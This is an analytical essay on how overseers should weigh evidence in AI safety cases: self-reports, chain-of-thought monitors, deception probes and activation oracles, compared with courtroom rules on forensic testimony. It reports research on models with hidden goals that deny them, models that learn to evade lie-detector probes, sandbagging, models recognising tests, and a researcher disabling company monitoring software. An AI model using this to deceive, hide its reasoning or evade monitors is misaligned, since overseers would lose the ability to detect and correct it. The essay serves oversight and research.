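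A language model writes the oracle's answer, which may look like a readout, and could do so without using the activations at all. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found many answers of this sort. While a Qwen model worked on a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, its oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. About half of the answers in one set were vague enough to fit almost any problem.

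Their most revealing test used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. A swimming pool problem, for example, might give the pool's area but not its length and width. The researchers copied neutral phrases from the model's work on the complete puzzle into its work on the incomplete one, so the oracle received activations for identical words from a model in two different situations. In 53 of 54 cases, it gave the same answer for both about whether information was missing, which suggests that it was mostly reconstructing the nearby text.

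In another test, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them. It had already learned the facts in its own training.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly defend activation oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. When asked to detect answers that flatter the user, an oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. The probabilities behind its answers were much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. Better training data also reduced hallucinations, although Bauer and colleagues say these are still frequent.

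One recommendation is to ask an oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the repeats match it. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. Requiring at least 80 per cent agreement among ten answers left about a fifth of the cases, and the answers were right in 94.3 per cent of those.

That helps filter out random errors, but it can't remove consistent ones. When Jakkli and colleagues asked what number a model was about to produce, the oracle kept outputting 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. An oracle with that bias could give the same wrong answer every time. The 94.3 per cent figure is informative only because the researchers already knew the secret words.

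An oracle's report therefore needs its own foundation, separate from that of the activations it describes. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, proposes two standard checks: running the oracle without activations to see whether its answer changes, and testing it where the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer. The oracle may add nothing if a developer can get the same information from a simpler tool. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, oracles did worse on average than a monitor that only read the transcript.

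An oracle could also share the faults of the model it describes. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles from the ordinary version of a model, then applied them to versions with secrets. In a real investigation, investigators may not have an earlier version that they know is clean.

### Are readings harder to shape than words?

Supporters of internal evidence can reply that even a flawed reading is better evidence than a model's word, because training acts on text and gives a model little incentive to make its activations look a certain way to observers. Good evidence supports this. The models with hidden goals had learned to deny them, but the probe still detected the false denials in most cases, with AUROCs above 0.9 for five of the eight. Ferrara's probes also detected changes that did not show up in the models' own reports.

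The protection is only partial, since models can alter some readings on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" rose to the top of the lens. Larger models tended to be better at this. Models were worse at ignoring a concept when told to. The concept appeared less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. For now, a model can apparently put a thought into the lens more easily than it can keep one out. This is encouraging for an overseer looking for bad intentions, but it is also a reason to be cautious about a reading full of good ones, because the model may have put them there.

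Training on words can also change the readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted. The model's behaviour also improved, and suppressing the new patterns mostly reversed the improvement. In this case the patterns shown by the lens affected behaviour, but a developer can't assume that they always will.

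A probe's readings can reverse even when nobody is trying to fool it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a probe that scored 0.261 after reinforcement learning that never used the probe, and offers a possible reason. If researchers fit a probe only on situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe could have learned to detect either. Once training rewards a false answer, a probe that learned to detect what the task calls for will score that answer as true.

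The protection is weakest when developers use the detector in training. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to flag possible lies for the raters whose preferences trained the model. In some settings, the trained model lied more than 85 per cent of the time and evaded the probe. It became honest instead when the probe caught a larger share of lies, or when training kept the model closer to its original behaviour. A low score from such a probe could come from either an honest model or an evasive one, so an overseer needs a detector that wasn't used in training.

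## Who could vouch for such evidence in a safety case, and should any be kept out?

An overseer who receives a low score from a deception probe can't tell from the number which version of the model produced it, whether the developer had used the same probe in training, or how many other probes gave worse results. Somebody has to know these things and answer questions about them. American courts have argued over who must do this when the evidence comes from a laboratory machine.

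### The analyst on unpaid leave

In August 2005, Donald Bullcoming drove into the back of a pickup truck in Farmington, New Mexico. A state laboratory tested his blood with a gas chromatograph and reported 0.21 grams of alcohol per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 that made the offence aggravated. The analyst, Curtis Caylor, signed the certificate. On the day of the trial, the prosecution announced that Caylor was on unpaid leave, without saying why. It called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had played no part in this test.

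New Mexico's highest court accepted Razatos as a substitute witness, reasoning that Caylor had only copied down the machine's reading. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, five to four, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011). Caylor had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the paperwork, that he followed the protocol, and that nothing happened to affect the result. Razatos couldn't confirm any of this, and didn't know why Caylor was on leave.

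The majority cited an estimate that 93 per cent of errors in laboratory blood-alcohol tests are human errors made before or after the machine analyses the sample. An analyst at one Colorado laboratory caused at least 206 flawed readings in three years by adding the wrong amount of a chemical to the samples.

An AI evaluation has similar steps. Somebody chooses the model version and the system prompt, decides which failed runs to discard, and sets the alarm threshold. A colleague who knows only how such evaluations usually work can't say whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the results.

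The decision rests on a defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses, so it would have been the same even if the test had been perfectly reliable. Nobody is on trial in a safety case, and an overseer can accept a substitute if other evidence supplies what is missing. In a part of the opinion that only Justice Scalia joined, Justice Ginsburg suggested that Razatos could have provided such evidence by retesting the stored blood and testifying about his own result. Justice Sotomayor added that the Court had not decided what would happen if a supervisor had watched the test, or if the prosecution had offered only the machine's raw printout.

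A model is easier to retest than a blood sample, because a developer that keeps the weights can let an outsider rerun the evaluation as often as necessary. The outsider then has first-hand knowledge of the new result. But a rerun can't show what happened earlier, such as which results the developer threw away or whether the probe was used in training.

Prosecutors later tried having a substitute expert give an independent opinion based on an absent analyst's findings. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that when those findings support the opinion only if they are true, the expert is offering them for their truth. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) explains that the justices did not decide whether the findings were "testimonial", which they must also be for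 the right to confrontation to apply. Safety cases often contain the same kind of opinion. If a head of safety tells the board that a model is honest because the evaluation team found no deception, the board is relying on the evaluation team and needs to be able to question one of its members.

### The closest human

Caylor at least existed. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, imagines a murder case in which robots collect the DNA, an automated laboratory analyses it, and a language model writes the report. Coleman argues that prosecutors should have to produce a "proximate witness", the closest suitable human, to testify on the machine's behalf. Four principles would guide a court in choosing one:

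- **Involvement:** how much the person had to do with the technology or with producing this piece of evidence.
- **Knowledge:** whether the person can explain how the process works and how often it goes wrong.
- **Representativeness:** how many of the stages and technologies the person can answer for.
- **Responsibility:** whether the person is responsible for the process, the people in it or this result.

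A court could require one witness to satisfy all four, or several witnesses between them. If nobody qualified, it would exclude the machine's statement.

Coleman mainly argues that a defendant's dignity requires a human accuser, and that argument has no counterpart in a safety case. The four principles still help an overseer see how a sponsor can fall short. For example, a vice-president may be responsible for an evaluation without knowing how it works, or the contractor who ran it may not be responsible for anything.

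Coleman also rules out rubber-stamping. A person who reviews an automated report needs enough time and information to check it, and the authority to reject it. Safety engineers have long had the same concern. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. A safety case signed by someone who had no power to refuse is a good example.

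### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Access | What a false assurance could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran the evaluation | The particular run | Low | Evaluation logs, but perhaps not training records | A job or a reputation |
| Developer's safety team | How the whole case fits together | Low | The widest | Penalties and lost trust, mostly for the company |
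| Outside auditor | What the developer showed it, and what it tested itself | Highest, unless the developer controls publication | Whatever the developer agrees to | Its reputation |
| Another model | What its input and training contain | Depends on how much it shares with the first model | Whatever somebody gives it | Nothing |
| The model itself | Possibly some internal states, with uncertain accuracy | None | Its current context | Nothing |

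The engineer knows things that may never reach a report, for example that the first two runs crashed or that a colleague reworded a prompt after a bad result. But the engineer works for the company whose product is under review, and could suffer as much for telling an awkward truth as for giving a careless assurance.

The safety team can answer for more stages, but only for what its members have checked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February after finding that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Because Anthropic did not know about this gap in February, even an honest sponsor questioned then would have given the wrong answer.

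An outside auditor has less reason to protect the product, but what it knows depends on its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Like Razatos, the reviewers could say whether the account made sense but not whether the tests happened as described.

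Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. This arrangement is sensible because readers can at least tell how much of the argument is hidden.

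An auditor with still more access can test a safeguard directly. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This result, which no one could have vouched for from Anthropic's documents alone, is some evidence that reading a model's chain of thought is useful, provided the model needs to plan in writing.

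For auditors, access seems scarcer than money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but an auditor still needs a company's permission to inspect its private systems.

### Models as sponsors

Suppose a model states that it has no hidden goals, and an auditor asks whether that statement was honest. An honest model will say yes, but so will a model that lied to protect a goal, since admitting the lie would reveal the goal. The second answer therefore can't justify trusting the model, because the auditor would already have to trust the model to believe it.

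A model's output can still be good evidence about the model if someone else has measured how accurate it is. Hollinsworth and colleagues could often tell lies from honest denials by comparing the probabilities that models gave to "Yes" and "No". They could check their results because they had trained the models and knew which ones had hidden goals. The researchers, rather than the model they measured, vouch for this method.

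A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a transcript contains misconduct, and uses a monitor that misses 20 per cent of misconduct and never flags a clean transcript. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. If a second monitor with the same miss rate, whose misses are independent of the first's, also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. But if the second monitor is a copy that misses the same cases, the chance stays at about 17 per cent.

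A more independent observer may know less about the model it is checking. In Transluce's experiment, an observer running on the assistant's own weights detected misconduct better than a more capable outside model that only read the transcript. But an observer that shares the assistant's weights may also share its faults. An overseer could use both observers and look most closely at the cases where they disagree.

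Even if the second model comes from a different company, somebody has to test it on cases with known answers. Otherwise the overseer will have two unverified assessments. The jury of models in the security study by Li and colleagues missed most of the incorrect analyses, even when it had reference answers.

A model's criticism of a safety case is more useful than its approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". If Claude points out a missing step, a human reader can check whether it is missing. The reader learns little from Claude endorsing the conclusion, because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

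### What developers publish and who signs it

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, use all three kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, which covers automated interviews about the model's welfare, how often the model writes about being graded, how well it can control its chain of thought, and tests of the network's internals. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without specifying in advance which results would change its conclusion.

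Anthropic's overall judgement on misalignment comes from its August *Risk Report*. One of the report's eight main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. Few people could vouch for all four kinds of evidence, so an overseer would probably need several sponsors.

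In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of incidents involving Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. An overseer would want to know which evidence in that report came from Opus 5.5.

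It isn't obvious whom to ask to vouch for such evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors for the main report and two for the internal review. The judgements in the September 2026 cards come from an unnamed "we".

OpenAI and Google disclose some of the same kinds of evidence. OpenAI published an investigation of its accidental grading of chains of thought, and Redwood Research then reviewed the investigation. METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Google described the training run in which a misplaced penalty made a model's reasoning less candid. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta also gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on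 earlier arrangements, but METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Outsiders can therefore inspect a good deal, but mostly when the developer invites them. An auditor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, though METR hasn't always been. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low.

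### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how much reviewers can do with almost no inside access. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's test results showed it lacked at least one.

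Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked from published documents, and the company only clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on their draft. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that looks for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step in the argument. Each reviewer read the case alone before discussing it, to avoid all settling on the same concerns. They then worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case failed.

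Many of the reviewers' findings were about missing information. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision. A sponsor from the company could probably have answered most of these questions in an afternoon.

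A deeper problem was the company's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. These cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do severe damage before anyone reacts, although both were accidents and a saboteur would also have to hide the purpose of the change.

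The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which made the review possible.

Evidence can have a named sponsor even if, as they recommend, organisations rather than individuals act as authors of safety cases and nobody is blamed for honest mistakes. The company can take responsibility for the case and still name the person who can answer questions about each piece of evidence. Avoiding blame matters because an engineer who expects punishment will be slower to mention a discarded run.

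### Why not let everything in?

The obvious objection to excluding any of this evidence is that exclusion rules exist largely to protect jurors, who have no training and hear one case. Members of a review board can read a model's denial and discount it in light of how the model was trained, so excluding the denial just leaves them with less information.

Justice Kennedy made a similar argument in his *Bullcoming* dissent, in defence of an ordinary jury. The jurors had heard Razatos admit that he had not seen the test, and the defence was free to call Caylor. Kennedy thought making the prosecution call Caylor was a "hollow formality". He also pointed out that the laboratory identified samples by number, so the names stayed separate until testing was over. This guards against a biased analyst, and an AI evaluation could do the same by hiding from graders which model wrote each transcript.

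One reply is that misleading evidence also sways experts. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski published experiments in which American judges decided hypothetical cases. Information the judges should have ignored, such as a privileged conversation, often influenced them, though they did better on some tasks, such as deciding whether police had grounds for a search. AI researchers are vulnerable too. Barez and colleagues found that many papers on chain of thought treat the visible text as an account of the model's computation. This reply is strongest for fluent, first-person explanations and much weaker for a probe score with a published error rate, since an expert can calculate how far the score should change their view.

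Another reply is that the developer chooses what the overseers see. Expertise doesn't help much with this, because even an expert can't know what is in transcripts they haven't seen. But excluding evidence wouldn't replace what is missing. The overseers should instead ask for the rest of the transcripts or choose the sample themselves. The reply is therefore strongest when the developer refuses such requests, and has little force when an auditor has free access to the logs.

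Another problem with the objection is that once a board counts low probe scores in a model's favour, the developer has a reason to produce them, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all with the same hidden goal, and tests each with a probe that catches 94 per cent of such models. If the misses are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one version passes, and the company will submit one that does. Training directly against the probe would be worse. This concern applies to any measure that the developer can check repeatedly before submission, but hardly to a test that an auditor keeps secret and runs once on the final version.

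Even here, the harm comes from rewarding the evidence rather than from seeing it, so a board could read every probe score and still refuse to count a low score in the model's favour.

### No weight until somebody supplies the foundation

Excluding an item takes it out of the case, whereas giving it no weight means leaving it in but treating its likelihood ratio as one, so that it doesn't change the estimate of risk. Rule 104(b) lets a judge admit an item on condition that the proponent later proves the fact its relevance depends on. An overseer could similarly keep a chain of thought in the file at no weight until somebody tests whether the model regularly writes down what it is doing.

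This is usually better than exclusion, since an item that stays in the file can prompt an investigation. It should apply only to reassuring statements. If a model writes that it has disabled a monitor, nobody should wait for a validation study before checking the monitor. The statement may be false, but an unnecessary check would do much less harm than ignoring a true report.

The experiments with judges suggest that people find it hard to ignore an item once they have read it. A board can partly solve this by deciding in two stages. Its members first write down their conclusion from a version of the safety case without the disputed item, and then read the full version. If they approve the model only after reading the item, they have given it weight, even if they meant not to. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case similarly recommend that reviewers form their own view of a case's weakest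 parts before they read the developer's.

It makes sense to exclude a few items from the main argument. A model's assurance that it has no hidden goals is easy to believe, and it is easy to train a model to give one, but nobody has yet shown that such assurances depend on whether the goals exist. Šekrst would exclude reports like these, and so would Coleman's rule, since no engineer or auditor could honestly vouch for what the model said. The developer should still archive the transcript, because investigators will want it if the model later turns out to have had such a goal.

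## What should each kind of evidence have to show before overseers rely on it?

Courts ask whether an exhibit is genuine, whether an expert's method works, and whether the expert applied it properly to the case. Overseers of AI models need answers to the same questions, including measurements of how reliable the method is. Training can reward a model for the very output that the developer later offers as evidence, so overseers also need that output's training history. The developer holds nearly all the material that could contradict the evidence, so anyone challenging it needs access to that material.

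These five parts make up a foundation, and what each one demands depends on the kind of evidence:

| Part | Self-report | Chain of thought | Interpretability output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The whole conversation, with the system prompt and model version | The raw text, or a clear label if it is a summary † | Activations from the disputed run; the tool's version on record † |
| Training history | Whether training made this wording the model's default answer † | Which graders could see the reasoning, for this model and any whose reasoning it learned from | Whether anyone used the tool to train the model or to choose between versions |
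| Measured reliability | Proof that the answer changes with the state it describes †; error rates for a fixed wording | How many planted violations the monitor misses, and how much worse it does without the reasoning † | Miss and false-alarm rates on models with known secrets; for circuits, agreement between two analysts † |
| Proper application | The wording that the testers used, plus control questions | The monitor that the testers used, with any differences disclosed †; evidence that the model needed the reasoning † | A setting where the behaviour would appear; for a label, an intervention on this transcript |
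| Access | Freedom to question the same model version | Raw chains and relevant details of the architecture † | Freedom to rerun the tool and to try a rival one |

A dagger marks a demand that appears in much the same form in a published proposal. The others are inferences from court rules and experiments on models.

### Where the published demands come from

The requirements marked with daggers for self-reports come from Šekrst's admissibility test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes most of those for chains of thought. The requirement to label summaries comes from the licensing statement of Li and colleagues.

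Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes that developers show that the model can't do the dangerous task without writing down its reasoning. This is hard to test. If testers block only the reasoning section, the model may reason in its reply instead, and so look more capable without written reasoning than it is. If the model deliberately underperforms, it will look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error.

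Even after showing that a model needed its reasoning, overseers still need to measure how well the monitor works. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures on tasks where models needed their reasoning. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they can't show how often monitoring fails to catch dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

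*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires records in general to be authentic and linked to a particular version of the system. That link is easy to lose with internal evidence, because tables of activations from different runs look much the same. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) treats mix-ups of this evidence as a practical risk, and measures how much audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

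Some interpretability tools now generate thousands of explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes that experts check a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent, and that regulators treat an explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a human or causal check. A 5 per cent sample would show whether a tool is often wrong, but it has a 95 per cent chance of missing any particular explanation. Someone should therefore also check any explanation that a safety case depends on.

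For circuits, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the principle that two auditors should reach the same conclusion. It finds that circuit evidence fails this test when analysts make different but defensible choices, even if they standardise any one of those choices or compare only circuits of the same size. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' "general logic", and a company could file a circuit diagram for this purpose that a second analyst would not reproduce.

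*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for circuit claims and a tool that uses a language model to check write-ups for the required evidence. The tool would catch a missing control experiment but not a badly run one.

### Training history is the hardest part to check

Davies and Bearman scored 21 things developers could disclose and selected five. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture. They would also report how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. Davies and Bearman left out training pressure on the reasoning because outsiders often can't verify it and developers consider their training methods commercially sensitive.

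That is a sensible choice for a list that companies might agree to publish. But all these measurements could still look good after training had removed the admission an overseer most needs. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in one in a thousand of the affected training attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal and otherwise write as before, leaving its monitorability score unchanged.

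Redwood couldn't work out how much grading this would take because it depends on the scale of OpenAI's training, which is commercially sensitive. That scale may be so large that a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in almost any published experiment.

Schulz describes a way to measure how much pressure a model's reasoning can withstand. Researchers help the model hide its reasoning from a monitor by explaining how the monitor works, suggesting tricks, giving it private space to plan, and searching automatically for better tricks. Then they train it against the monitor. In the experiments Schulz cites, models evaded the monitor completely with enough training. A developer would then have to show that ordinary training had exerted less pressure than this evasion required, and Schulz calls that comparison an open problem.

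*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause of unmonitorable reasoning: a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. Even a perfect record of what the graders saw would leave this out, so an overseer should also ask what training rewarded.

Overseers also have to decide how to treat facts that a developer hasn't disclosed. Redwood found OpenAI's investigation very reasonable if readers assume the missing facts favour the developer, a bit weaker if they ignore claims that come without evidence, and unconvincing if they assume the worst, that the developer reported selectively to persuade. For deployment decisions, overseers should assume the worst about any fact the developer could have shown an auditor in confidence. Trade secrecy explains why a developer would withhold the scale of a training run from the public, but not from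 an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Companies already disclose some of what an overseer would need. Davies and Bearman graded the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave all three full marks for reporting how much the reasoning helps a monitor and partial marks on the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting on all five indicators is feasible, since at least one company has reported on each. However, a partial mark may mean that a company covered a single domain or published only a summary, so the audit doesn't show that companies can publish everything the proposal asks for.

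Outsiders can use some of the tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, along with code for calculating the score. But to run the tests on a closed model, outsiders still need the model's raw reasoning.

### Would a deceptive model have looked the same?

An overseer can turn measured reliability into a likelihood ratio. After Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one critic expressed the idea by asking whether the company would have observed the same things if the model were deceptive and misaligned. If so, the likelihood ratio is one, and the observations give the overseer no reason to become more or less doubtful.

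A member of the team behind the card replied that the team had also tested early snapshots of the model, and that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up more at some stage. Whether or not that is right, overseers need this kind of answer because it rests on a result that a deceptive model would have been less likely to produce.

### An invented case: the leaked answers

The following case and its numbers are invented. A model takes a mathematics test, and the developer later discovers that the answers had leaked onto a web page the model could open. The score matters to the safety case, so the overseer wants to know whether the model used the leaked answers. Before seeing any evidence from the model, the overseer puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it did not, or a 10 per cent chance that it cheated.

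The developer then offers three items:

| Item | Probability if the model avoided the answers | Probability if it used them | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says it avoided them | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| A monitor finds its reasoning clean | 0.97 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| A probe reads low | 0.99 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

Each likelihood ratio is the probability of an item of evidence if the model avoided the answers, divided by its probability if the model used them. If the items are independent, the overseer can multiply the starting odds of 9 to 1 by all three ratios. Since 9 × 1.09 × 3.2 × 5.0 is about 157, the odds that the model avoided the answers are now about 157 to 1, and the probability that it used them is about 0.6 per cent.

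Counting runs makes the result easier to check. Among 1,000 runs like this one, the model avoids the answers in 900 and uses them in 100. All three items are reassuring in about 847 of the 900 honest runs and in 5.4 of the 100 dishonest ones. So when all three items are reassuring, the run is dishonest in about 5.4 of 852 cases, or 0.6 per cent.

The model's own statement contributes almost nothing. Without it, the doubt would be 0.7 per cent.

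### When the monitor and the probe miss the same runs

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the monitor and the probe fail for unrelated reasons. The monitor misses 30 per cent of dishonest runs and the probe misses 20 per cent, so if their misses are independent, 6 per cent of dishonest runs get past both.

The reasoning and the probe could easily miss the same runs far more often than that. Suppose the model opened the page while looking for a formula and persuaded itself that the answers were hints. Its reasoning would contain no plan to cheat, and a probe for deception might read low because the model wasn't saying anything it believed was false. If both miss the same 18 per cent of dishonest runs, their combined likelihood ratio is about 5.3 instead of 16. The final odds fall to about 52 to 1, and the remaining doubt rises to 1.9 per cent.

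That is three times the earlier doubt, although neither detector has become worse on its own. Korbak and colleagues hope that several layers of monitoring will fail independently, but a developer has to test for this. It can run both detectors on the same 300 planted violations, which are runs where researchers arranged for the model to cheat, and count how many both miss. The count should be about 18 if the misses are independent, and about 54 in the worse case. The conclusion depends on this count, so reporting only the separate miss rates is not enough.

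Adding more detectors may not help. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test. Every result then depends on that strategy, which limits how much the results can reveal together. In the invented case, suppose the model recognises the review in 10 of the 100 dishonest runs and can fool any detector in those runs. The overseer's doubt then cannot fall below about 1.1 per cent, even with fifty detectors.

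### What 300 planted violations can prove

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations, a developer would need to test it on 299 independent planted violations without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the probability of catching all 299 would be 0.99 to the power 299, which is just under 5 per cent. If the detector misses one, the requirement rises to 473 violations. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000 violations without a miss.

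The certificate would be worth obtaining. If the monitor in the invented case missed only 1 per cent of dishonest runs, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 97, compared with about 17 for the developer's three items combined.

But the violations have to be independent, and test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. Suppose the 300 cases are 25 variants on each of 12 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The correction divides the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent cases. If the detector misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 3.3 per cent. The correction is approximate, but ignoring it always makes the detector look more reliable than the test shows.

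An expert tester creates a similar problem. If the tester spends a day questioning a model and adapts each question to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole day as one trial.

Readers often can't do this sort of calculation from published figures. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can't calculate from this how many responses were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

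Results of zero need particular care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted challenge tasks with thirty attempts at each. In Google's report on a Gemini model, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge. These results measure different quantities, so they are not directly comparable. A reported "0%" with no sample size may not mean that nothing happened, since a small number can round down to zero.

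### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

A miss rate measured on planted violations applies to real violations only if the two are alike. Kaur shows that without a reason to think they are, a perfect test result places no upper limit on how often harm occurs in use, because the harm could be concentrated in situations the test rarely includes.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this doesn't show how well the tests represent real attackers, because most users aren't trying to cause harm. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

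Researchers can plant violations in ways that make them too easy to detect. If they instruct a model to use leaked answers, its reasoning may mention the instruction, and the monitor only has to detect that. A model that cheats on its own initiative has no instruction to mention, so the measured miss rate would be too low and overseers would trust clean reasoning too much.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rebuilt its test environment so that models could no longer reliably distinguish real deployment data from similar tasks run inside it. But when researchers prompted them to try, the models could still reliably tell alignment tests from harmless deployment data, because they recognised the test tasks themselves.

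The most convincing planted cases are therefore probably ordinary jobs with one change, such as an answer key left in a folder that the model has reason to open. Nobody tells the model to cheat, and the file-access logs show whether it opened the key. This is slower than telling it to cheat, because researchers have to wait for violations. An overseer should also keep some cases secret and ask whether the tested monitor had the same instructions and access as the one in daily use. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important difference between the two.

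### A lead and a reason to deploy

Evidence that is too weak to justify a deployment may still justify an investigation. In the invented case, each source is more informative when it raises an alarm than when it reassures. Starting from a 10 per cent chance that the model cheated, and using one source at a time, the overseer would reach these figures:

| Source | Chance of cheating after a reassuring result | Chance of cheating after an alarming result |
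|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 9% | 36% |
| Monitor | 3% | 72% |
| Probe | 2% | 90% |

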